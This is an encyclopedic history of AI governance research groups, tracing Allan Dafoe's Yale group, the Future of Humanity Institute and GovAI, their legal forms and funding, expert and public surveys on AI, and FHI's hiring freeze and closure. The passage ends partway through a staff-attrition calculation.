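# The history of AI governance research institutions: from Yale to Oxford to independent nonprofits

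## What AI governance research is, and the legal forms its institutions take

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the term also refers to the study of them. Researchers began forming groups to study AI governance at universities in the 2010s, and several have since left. The best-documented case began in 2016, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe gathered a small team at Yale University. The work continued at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy, and led to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford in 2018 and has worked outside the university since 2021. Other groups stayed in their universities, left for different reasons, or developed under the legal status of an existing charity.

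### Two senses of the term

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, defines AI governance both descriptively and normatively. Descriptively, it refers to the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Normatively, it refers to the aspiration that these promote good decisions, meaning ones that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. A voluntary code that no company follows is part of AI governance in the descriptive sense, but it fails in the normative sense. Dafoe's earlier Oxford slides for *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* gave nearly the same two definitions, without "safe" in the list. He also stressed that governance extends well beyond government, since companies, professions and the public produce norms and institutions too.

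In his research agenda, also titled *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe wrote that researchers in the neighbouring field of AI safety work on the technical questions of how to build AI, while governance researchers work on the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. He split governance research into three clusters. Work on the "technical landscape" covers what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and how hard it is to make them safe. Work on "AI politics" examines how firms, governments and publics pursue their own interests. "Ideal governance" is the study of what those actors should build if they could cooperate. Research this wide calls for economists, lawyers, historians, philosophers and computer scientists. Few university departments employ all of them, so a group pursuing this agenda fits awkwardly into a faculty.

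### A field that started late

In August 2018 Dafoe still described scholarly attention to the AI revolution as "negligible". In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he attributed part of the delay to distance from the technology. AI researchers saw the problem first, and social scientists and policymakers followed about two years later. Almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the subject important, but some branches of the discipline prefer statistics and experiments, which are hard to apply to a future that nobody can describe with confidence. The 2018 agenda adds that no single actor has much incentive to fund the research, because the harms would fall largely on other countries and later generations. Career concerns probably mattered as well. Dafoe had long planned to turn to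 AI after tenure, and changed his mind only in 2016, when DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. This is one founder's account, given while he was recruiting for the field, and "negligible" is fair only for the politics of *advanced* AI, since other scholars were already working on privacy, algorithmic fairness and autonomous weapons.

Much of the early money and many of the early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some members came to rank risks from advanced AI among the most important problems to work on. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2016 most of the few organisations trying to reduce those risks had ties to the movement.

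In a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for the organisation and asked for more institutions with real policy expertise to work on the subject. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that year that Open Philanthropy drew on the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups and their funders.

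Early spending on the field was small. A post on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) roughly estimated spending on "AI strategy", the label then closest to AI governance, at $0.80 million in 2014, $0.93 million in 2015 and $1.50 million in 2016. These figures leave out people who worked on near-term AI policy. The same post lists Dafoe's Yale team among several very small groups whose members mostly drew low salaries or none. A group without a payroll needs little legal structure. By May 2018, however, Dafoe counted almost a dozen people at GovAI, and a group of that size needs an employer.

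### Three legal forms

Only a person or a registered body can legally sign employment contracts, accept grants and be liable for debts. A research group can use the legal status of a university or a charity, or acquire its own.

**A university centre** normally has no legal existence apart from its university. The university employs the staff, usually through a department or faculty, and signs the grant agreements and other contracts. A director may seek donations, but the university decides whether to accept them. The university can also close the centre, or do nearly as much damage by refusing to let it hire or renew staff contracts. The university usually owns the centre's name too, so a group that wants to keep the name when it leaves has to negotiate for it.

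The word "centre" in a group's name doesn't indicate its legal status, and centres often sit inside other centres, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who controls them. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) thanked both FHI and the University of Oxford as its institutional home, and named Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. GovAI was thus part of FHI, which was part of a faculty of the university, and only the university could employ anyone. An earlier case is the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which the Future of Life Institute dates to 2015 and which was led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, FHI's director. CEA's figures list it as an FHI project, funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute.

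**A fiscally sponsored project** relies on the legal status of an existing charity. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common American versions. Under "Model A", or comprehensive sponsorship, the sponsor runs the project as one of its own programmes and employs its staff. Under "Model C", the sponsor passes on grants to a project that remains a separate body with its own staff and contracts. Model A more closely resembles a university centre. GovAI's fiscal sponsor from 2021 to 2024 was the charity group Effective Ventures.

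In Model A the project has no separate legal existence, and its assets and liabilities are the sponsor's, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsor Due Diligence* explains. The sponsor therefore signs the contracts. Project leaders may raise money only on the sponsor's behalf and with its authorisation, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsor*. According to Business Law Today, founders give up legal control of the project to the sponsor's board, and the sponsor makes the final decision on how to spend the funds. In practice a sponsor may leave the research entirely to the project's director, but that freedom rests on agreement and habit, and a board that becomes worried about its own legal exposure can withdraw it.

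Who owns a project's name depends on the sponsorship model and the contract. The City of Chicago's guidance on sponsorship lists intellectual property among the differences between Model A and Model C. In Model A, the sponsor owns the project's assets, so it also owns the name unless the agreement says otherwise. The sponsor can also end the arrangement. Propel Nonprofits' *Fiscal Sponsorship Guide for Hosts* (2024) advises would-be sponsors to consider beforehand when they would terminate and whether another sponsor could take on the project. A project that settles these questions in writing, with a right to move its staff, money and name elsewhere, is in a much stronger position than a university centre, because both sides have treated its departure as normal. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship* lists starting new nonprofits among the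 purposes of comprehensive sponsorship.

**A separate charity** is its own legal person, and its board has final responsibility for it. In the United States, such a body usually seeks 501(c)(3) status, the tax status of charitable, scientific and educational nonprofits. The charity employs its staff, signs its contracts, raises its own money and owns its name. Only its board, or in extreme cases a regulator or court, can close it, and its remaining assets must then go to charitable purposes, not to the founders. It must also run the payroll, accounts, insurance and legal compliance that a host would otherwise handle. Although it is independent of a host, a charity that relies on one funder's grants can still close when they stop.

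### What a $1 million grant pays for

Hosts charge for their services. Universities recover "indirect costs", meaning buildings, administration and other shared services that can't be assigned to a single project. They usually set the rate as a percentage of direct costs, the money spent on the project itself. If the whole grant is G and the rate is r, the project gets G ÷ (1 + r). Fiscal sponsors usually take a percentage of all the money raised, so the project gets G × (1 − r), which is less than it would get from a university at the same rate.

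Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' indirect costs to 10 per cent of direct costs, as did the version published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. In the policy's example, $10 of a $110 grant may go on indirect costs. Sponsors often charge around 5 to 15 per cent, according to Business Law Today. The results below apply these rates to a grant of $1 million. The 50 per cent university rate and the 20 per cent overhead for a separate charity are assumptions for comparison.

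| Form | Rate | Host or administration | Left for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre, capped | 10% of direct costs | $90,909 | $909,091 |
| University centre, no cap | 50% of direct costs (assumed) | $333,333 | $666,667 |
| Sponsored project, low fee | 5% of the grant | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| Sponsored project, high fee | 15% of the grant | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| Separate charity | 20% of direct costs (assumed) | $166,667, spent by the charity itself | $833,333 |

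On these numbers, a university under a 10 per cent cap is cheaper for the funder than a sponsor that charges 10 per cent, which would keep $100,000. So a group that leaves a university does not necessarily save its funders money, and a small charity may spend more on administration than its former host charged.

Caps of this kind are common among foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work* sets a presumptive 10 per cent for universities but no fixed maximum for American nonprofits. The foundation will either accept the rate a nonprofit proposes or discuss it. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) also limits universities to 10 per cent, and counts only the first $25,000 of any subgrant towards the base on which the rate is calculated. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information*, an undated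 list for fundraisers, gives 10 per cent for the Gates Foundation's education and life sciences grants, 20 per cent for the Ford Foundation and zero for the Grable Foundation.

If a funder caps indirect costs at 10 per cent of direct spending, but a centre's shared services, such as buildings and accountants, cost 50 per cent, the university has to cover the other 40. On $909,091 of direct costs, that is a shortfall of about $364,000. University administrators can therefore see a centre as a burden even when its director thinks it is well funded. The gap is often smaller, because some indirect costs can be budgeted as direct costs. The Grable Foundation, for instance, will consider administrative expenses that a grantee budgets and justifies this way. For its *Indirect Cost Policy*, the MacArthur Foundation instead commissioned a study of tax filings from more than 130,000 American nonprofits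 to find out what indirect rates financially healthy organisations have.

The terms of a grant matter as much as the rate. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, and the recipient has to cover rent and administration from the overhead the funder allows. A recipient of general support may spend the money on any of its work, including an accountant or a researcher with no fixed topic yet. Karnofsky favoured something close to general support, arguing that philanthropists should give steady, long-term support to groups "based largely on their leadership and mission".

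Dafoe gave a reason for that preference in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute. Under what he called the product model, a funder pays for the answer to a specific question, as with vaccine research. Under the field-building model, the funder pays mainly for the by-products of research, which are trained people, contacts, and experts with enough standing that decision-makers listen to them. He guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lay outside the research product. Dafoe headed a group that stood to gain from this estimate, and he added that most researchers should probably still concentrate on producing good research. But a funder who accepts even half that figure has a reason to pay for an institution as well as its reports, and to care who controls it.

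The main dates in the passage from Yale to Oxford and out of the university, along with those of the grantmaker that helped to pay for it, are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | FHI opens at Oxford |
| 2015 | The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center starts as an FHI project |
| 2016 | Dafoe's research group forms at Yale |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority |
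| 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes an independent organisation |
| 2018 | GovAI opens at Oxford, inside FHI |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford, with Effective Ventures as its fiscal sponsor |
| 2024 | FHI closes |
| 2024 | Effective Ventures' sponsorship of GovAI ends |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |

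## From a Yale research group to an Oxford centre, 2016 to 2021

Before he worked on AI governance, Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers and reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to the Oxford Martin School's biography *Allan Dafoe*. His interest in AI predated this research. He told Wiblin and Harris that it began with a graph of rising computing power in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He started a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, hoping to study AI, but the department mostly examined how societies shape technology, and he moved to political science. His master's thesis included the case of Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers tried to shut out the world until the American navy intervened. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limit how far a society can choose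 its own future. He returned to this concern in his later work on AI races.

### The Yale group and its money

In 2016, after AlphaGo, Dafoe contacted Nick Bostrom and began working with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). That year he and Carrick Flynn started the Global Politics of AI Research Group. Flynn was a research project manager at FHI, so the group had a link to Oxford from the beginning. According to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, the group's mission was to help researchers and political actors choose the best strategy for the development of AI, and it had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. FHI had only about 24 people then, counting associates and support staff, so few of the group's members can have been paid for this work.

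FHI's review names the two founders but none of the other members. Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, was probably one of them, since she worked with Dafoe on a survey that was under way in 2016. Her Syracuse University CV dates her formal affiliation with the Oxford centre from 2018.

In December 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They asked how politics would differ in a world with AI far more capable than people, and which considerations should therefore carry extra weight in long-term AI policy. Oxford University Press published a version as a book chapter in 2020, and a case study in REF 2021, the British government's assessment of university research, cites it. The founders' other early work included the survey of AI researchers and an article for *MIT Technology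 Review*, in which Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended concern about existential risk from AI against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute listed all three as the institute's own work, so it is hard to say what the wider group of members and volunteers contributed.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totalling $299,320, for research on the global politics of advanced AI. That was about a fifth of what CEA estimated the whole field had spent in 2016. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and other research expenses. It also covered salary, relocation and health insurance connected with the work of Dafoe, a Yale professor, at FHI in Oxford, where he planned to do part of the research over the following year.

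### The move to Oxford

The group's name changed several times during the move. When Dafoe spoke at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, the host introduced him as a Yale professor and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) who was helping to build the "AI Politics and Policy Group", according to CEA's transcript. In its news for the last quarter of 2017, FHI announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but work mainly on future, more advanced systems. That December, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Dafoe still listed Yale as his first affiliation and FHI as his second. By May 2018 he was a senior research fellow at Oxford and director of what was now the Center for the Governance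 of AI.

On Open Philanthropy's recommendation, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave Oxford a further £323,646 (about $430,000) for the same research under Dafoe. In its report for 2018, GovAI said it had changed "Program" to "Center" in its name to signal its growth and its plans to grow further. The centre had five full-time researchers and the equivalent of one and a half project managers. It had received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and was collaborating with Zhang on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. FHI as a whole had won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

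Dafoe said in a University of Oxford profile that he valued the university partly because it made combining disciplines easy. He said his programme had brought together political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers. FHI had also already done years of work on advanced AI, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and it had an operations team that helped with recruitment until the hiring freeze.

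In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced that it was recruiting a leading specialist in international relations, with a strong interest in AI, from "a top US university". The passage doesn't name Dafoe, but the description fits him closely.

Other explanations for the move are inference. Dafoe had originally planned to put off working on AI until he had tenure, which assistant professors at American universities usually lack. At Oxford he held a research post in "the International Politics of AI", so he no longer had to fit the subject around a career in the study of war, and that may have mattered a good deal. Yet he told Wiblin and Harris that he had found sympathetic professors at both Yale and Oxford who would supervise students in the field, and his list of talks includes a panel on AI and global security that he chaired at Yale. Open Philanthropy paid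 for the work at both universities, so Yale was not an obstacle to funding. The evidence suggests that he moved more because of FHI's appeal than because of any problem at Yale.

### When GovAI began

GovAI once stated on its website that Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 as the successor to two groups, the Yale group of 2016 and the Oxford programme of 2017. The website now says that GovAI was founded at Yale in 2016 and became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. According to Dafoe's Oxford Martin School biography, GovAI began at Oxford, and he was a professor at Yale "before 2016". That date can't be right, because he still gave Yale as his affiliation in December 2017.

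The accounts differ mainly in what they count as a founding. The name "Centre for the Governance of AI" dates from 2018, and the organisation outside the university dates from 2021. But 2016 is the better date for the start of the group, because the director, research programme and main funder stayed the same from the Yale period into the Oxford one, and GovAI's report for 2018 describes the last step as a change of name. The group was only partly a Yale foundation, since Flynn worked for FHI and FHI reported the group as one of its own achievements.

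### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe finished the first draft of *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017, while he was still at Yale, and published version 1.0 in August 2018. It was meant to help newcomers, who were asking what they could work on in a field with no textbook and few supervisors. Dafoe compared its three clusters of research to the problem of building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the conflicting interests of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan they might all accept.

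The agenda opens with a scenario. A leading AI company realises that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. Governments, competitors and the company itself would then have to decide quickly what to do. Dafoe identified four routes from advanced AI to catastrophe:

- rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow
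- AI could upset the military balance and lead great powers into a preventive or accidental war
- developers could build superhuman systems that do not share human values
- competition could force people to give up what they care about, a little at a time, to keep up with their rivals

On **the technical landscape**, the agenda turns first to whether progress could be sudden. Dafoe used a simple function to show how this might happen. Suppose that progress depends on whichever of three inputs is scarcest, so that

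f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

The inputs X, Y and Z could be computing power, data and algorithms. If X is 0 while Y and Z are 1, the result is 0. Raising X to 1 immediately raises the result to 1, which Dafoe called an "unjammed bottleneck". If X and Y are 0 and Z is 1, Z is an "overhang", a stock of one input that has no effect until the others catch up. An observer who watched only the results would see no change for years and then a jump, so governments that wait for visible evidence would have little time left to act.

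**AI politics** covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. Its central problem is the race, in which each company or country fears that time spent on safety will let a competitor get ahead. Technical questions matter too, including how much safety would cost. In his December 2017 talk, Dafoe said that making an advanced system safe might add anywhere from 10 to 1,000 per cent to development costs. A company might pay an extra 10 per cent voluntarily, but if it paid an extra 1,000 per cent it would probably lose the race unless its rivals had agreed to pay too. Such an agreement would work only if outsiders could tell whether a system was safe. Dafoe also asked whether developers could do the safety work alongside other development, or only at the end, when the pressure to release would be greatest.

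**Ideal governance** concerns the values that institutions should serve and the mechanisms that could make powerful actors accept them. Dafoe told the *Journal of International Affairs* that clear successes in governing powerful technologies are rare. His main example of failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. He told Wiblin and Harris that he largely blamed Stalin for that failure, so it was not a clean test of whether binding international control can work.

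By the table of contents, the technical landscape takes up 19 pages, AI politics 14 and ideal governance only four. Dafoe had made more progress on identifying what could go wrong than on working out what to build instead. The last part also lacked a distinct name at first. In the December 2017 slides and the abstract for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford's CISAC, it was called "AI governance", the same term as the field itself.

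He also acknowledged that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks, partly because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave them priority, including many effective altruists. He described it as neither concise nor complete, and deliberately ranked no topic above the others. He thanked Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy among the people whose input had helped most, so a leading figure at the group's main funder helped shape its programme. GovAI later credited its own agenda with helping to define the field, and the agenda did give new researchers a shared overview of the field's topics.

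GovAI's early work was mostly on politics. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* measured China's AI capabilities against its ambitions. Other researchers studied export controls, antitrust law and whether greater investment in a conflict favours attack or defence. The best-known proposal closer to ideal governance was the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of any extremely large profits.

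### The survey of AI researchers

Work on the technical landscape needed forecasts, and AI researchers were the obvious people to ask. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which Dafoe and Zhang co-authored, reported a survey of researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey took place in 2016, and its main estimate rests on 259 respondents, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts.

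Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as a 10 per cent chance by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another. The authors fitted a smooth probability curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that AI will have passed the test by year t, the group's forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

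The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent. The average can obscure deep disagreement. If half of the respondents were sure that AI would reach the milestone within 20 years and the other half were sure that it would take more than a century, the average would be 50 per cent throughout the years in between.

By this method, the researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years (by 2061). They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027 and work as a surgeon by 2053. Respondents from Asia expected much earlier dates than respondents from North America did.

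The survey also showed how much a question's wording can matter. Other respondents estimated when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The authors regarded the two questions as roughly equivalent, but answers to the second put the date 120 years away instead of 45. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes part of such differences to the extra time that economic deployment takes. However, the 2016 question was only about whether such machines *could* be built. Dafoe warned against treating the results as especially reliable, since researchers who are good at building AI may be poor at predicting it.

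Later surveys moved the dates forward, though the change came late. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the subject of *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a median of 2060 for machines that can do almost all human tasks. The next two surveys by Katja Grace's team then differed by 13 years:

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
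|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2060 in the second row is based on the 13-year shift reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. *Futures with Digital Minds* gives 2050 for the same survey but also reports a 13-year shift, and those two figures can't both be right. The gap between the answers to the two questions remained very large throughout, and was 69 years in 2023. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now point to the 2030s, earlier than any of these surveys. The date from the 2016 survey was a weak guide to the future, but the survey remains valuable as the start of a series, because repeating its questions showed how quickly experts changed their minds.

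### The survey of the American public

The agenda listed the public as a political actor, but little was known about public opinion on AI. Zhang and Dafoe had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. They publicly registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They also weighted the answers to match the adult population. GovAI published the findings in January 2019.

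Forty-one per cent of respondents supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Support was much higher among people with college degrees (57 per cent) than among those with a high-school education or less (29 per cent), and higher among men (47 per cent) than women (35 per cent). Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) pointed out that support was weakest among those least likely to design AI and most likely to suffer from it. Yet 82 per cent agreed that AI or robots needed careful management. Respondents had most confidence in university researchers (50 per cent) and the US military (49 per cent) to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and least in Facebook. With 2,000 respondents the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the one-point gap between researchers and the military is not meaningful.

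The survey also contained an experiment. Respondents who read about the dangers of an AI arms race between the United States and China were slightly less likely than others to support more spending on military AI. Neither a nationalist message nor a warning that AI might threaten humanity had this effect.

Support was lower for developing "high-level machine intelligence", which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Only 31 per cent supported developing it, and 27 per cent were opposed. Thirty-four per cent expected it to be bad for humanity, including 12 per cent who expected it to be extremely bad, while 26 per cent expected it to be good. The median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Machine-learning researchers had given AI about a 10 per cent chance of outperforming humans within a decade,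 but under a stricter definition that required machines to beat all humans at every task.

More recent polls show a warier public. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults, of whom 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but thinking worse of it, and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Data centres, which were not among the 2018 survey's main findings, have also become an issue. In a YouGov poll (2026), 48 per cent of Americans thought new ones bad for the country and 22 per cent thought them good. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought serious harm to humanity very likely if companies develop such systems without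 proper safeguards. These pollsters asked different questions from Zhang and Dafoe, so the figures are not directly comparable. But in 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot, Americans already wanted AI to be carefully managed.

### Affiliates in other institutions

The centre worked with people it did not employ, such as Zhang. She earned her doctorate at Yale, spent 2017–18 as a visiting scholar at Nuffield College, Oxford, and became a GovAI research affiliate in 2018. She then held posts at MIT and Harvard and continued to publish with Dafoe. Some other affiliates came from ETH Zurich and elsewhere in Europe and the United States, and often spent time in Oxford.

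Between 2019 and 2020, GovAI's core team grew from 7 researchers to 9, and its group of affiliates and collaborators grew from 16 to 21. The affiliates in 2020 included Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Hiski Haukkala, a specialist in international relations at the University of Tampere. Flynn, the co-founder of the original group, had moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, as had Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner. Among the other affiliates, Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, Andrew Trask at DeepMind and Peter Cihon at GitHub.

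The arrangement extended the centre's reach at little cost. For example, OpenAI researchers led a 2020 report on how AI developers can make their safety claims verifiable, and its 59 authors included three GovAI researchers and six affiliates. But the arrangement also makes GovAI's output hard to measure, because the annual reports list papers that affiliates wrote while working for someone else. Affiliates also answered to their own employers, so Dafoe could not direct their work as he could his staff's.

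GovAI's summer fellowship, which began in 2019, drew over 250 applications for five places. Also in 2019, Jade Leung completed the group's first Oxford doctorate, with a thesis on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. By 2020 GovAI also had support from the European Research Council and growing ties with Oxford's departments of politics and computer science. Affiliates could join without a university contract, but new staff needed one, and GovAI could add them only when FHI was free to hire.

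## The Future of Humanity Institute: its hiring freeze and closure at Oxford

FHI came under a hiring freeze in late 2020, soon after reaching its greatest size, and closed in April 2024. Most of what outsiders know about these years comes from people who worked there. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, warned that his account in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, was neither unbiased nor complete. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a long magazine article by Ough, draws on interviews with Bostrom and many former staff. The chair of the Faculty of Philosophy declined to speak to Ough, and the university sent only a short statement, so we know the faculty's reasons mainly through people who resented its decisions.

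### Growth on outside money

Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy when he learned that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, planned to fund Oxford research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift at the time, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across disciplines, but FHI was administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy.

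At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalled that this pushed it towards candidates whose work other academics would recognise. A shortage of money also affected what the staff studied. They worked on the ethics of human enhancement for an EU-funded project, and later on risk models for Amlin, a reinsurance company. Sandberg admitted that insurance was "not a natural fit".

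Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, and much larger grants followed. FHI's main sources of money were these:

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's technology programme | £1.2 million |
| 2012–2014 | A private donor to that programme | £225,000 |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
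| Before 2016 | Other private donors | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, general support | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy, several programmes | up to £13.4 million |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, research scholars | £1.3 million |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy, research scholars | $3.1 million |

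The first five rows total a little over £4 million for about a decade. The 2018 award, which came from the largest donation in the faculty's history, was worth up to three times as much. By July 2022 FHI had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, so a single funder had taken over Martin's earlier role.

The new money paid for more people and more kinds of work. In 2018 FHI started the Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. FHI also set up a biosafety team and scholarships for doctoral students. Its AI governance group became its largest team. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. It had outgrown the faculty that housed it, as Ough noted, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

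According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the 2018 award was a series of awards totalling up to £13,428,434 over three years. Part of the money depended on successful hiring, a condition that later turned out to matter. By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last updated the amount, it had committed $12,250,810, roughly 70 per cent of the maximum at about $1.30 to the pound.

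### From the freeze to the closure

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said in its closing statement that the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. Ough dated the hiring freeze to late 2020, and a job advertisement supports him, because FHI was still inviting applications for research posts at every level until 19 October that year. Sandberg also wrote that the faculty imposed the freeze, but Ough wrote that the university did.

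The hiring freeze had exceptions. Ough reported that FHI could occasionally negotiate to have it eased, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended the $3.1 million for research scholars, to be paid through the university. But the exceptions were too few to replace the people who left.

GovAI left in 2021, and FHI moved that year to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. By June 2022, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had run much of the institute's administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month. To replace her, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

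In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom over an old email and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough's sources, the university refused to speak to them because it considered this a matter for the director, even though he was suspended. Bostrom returned in August.

Senior staff looked for a way to save FHI throughout this period. They considered having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive took over management. They also considered joining an Oxford college, leaving the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics, with which they held talks. None of these plans worked. Many staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to Physics, though Ough offered no evidence for this.

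In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, heard about the closure the following March from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, nineteen years after it began as a three-year project.

### How a faculty can stop a group that has money

As a university centre, FHI raised its own money but did not hold it or employ its own staff. Its *Support FHI* page explained that donors in the United States could give through a separate body, Americans for Oxford, by choosing FHI from a drop-down menu. An early FHI job advertisement sent applicants to Oxford's recruitment site, where the vacancies were listed under "Philosophy Faculty".

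Even after the university had accepted a grant, FHI could not spend the money until the faculty made it available in an account. For one small grant, this step alone took 308 emails. FHI's administrators began jokingly using "the Oxford" as a unit for the work of reading and writing 308 emails. To hire a new researcher, they then needed the faculty to approve the post, convene a panel and issue a contract.

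FHI's own employment policy made it especially vulnerable to a hiring freeze. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces Sandberg's advice to anyone hoping to copy the institute. He explained that Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss people, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them. The policy let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant the institute needed a steady supply of recruits just to stay the same size.

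A simple calculation shows how fast such a group shrinks when recruitment stops. Suppose that 40 people have contracts of two and a half years, with end dates spread evenly. Each year 40 per cent of the contracts run out, and 70 per cent of those people leave. After t years the number of staff is

N(t) = 40 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7)ᵗ = 40 × 0.72ᵗ

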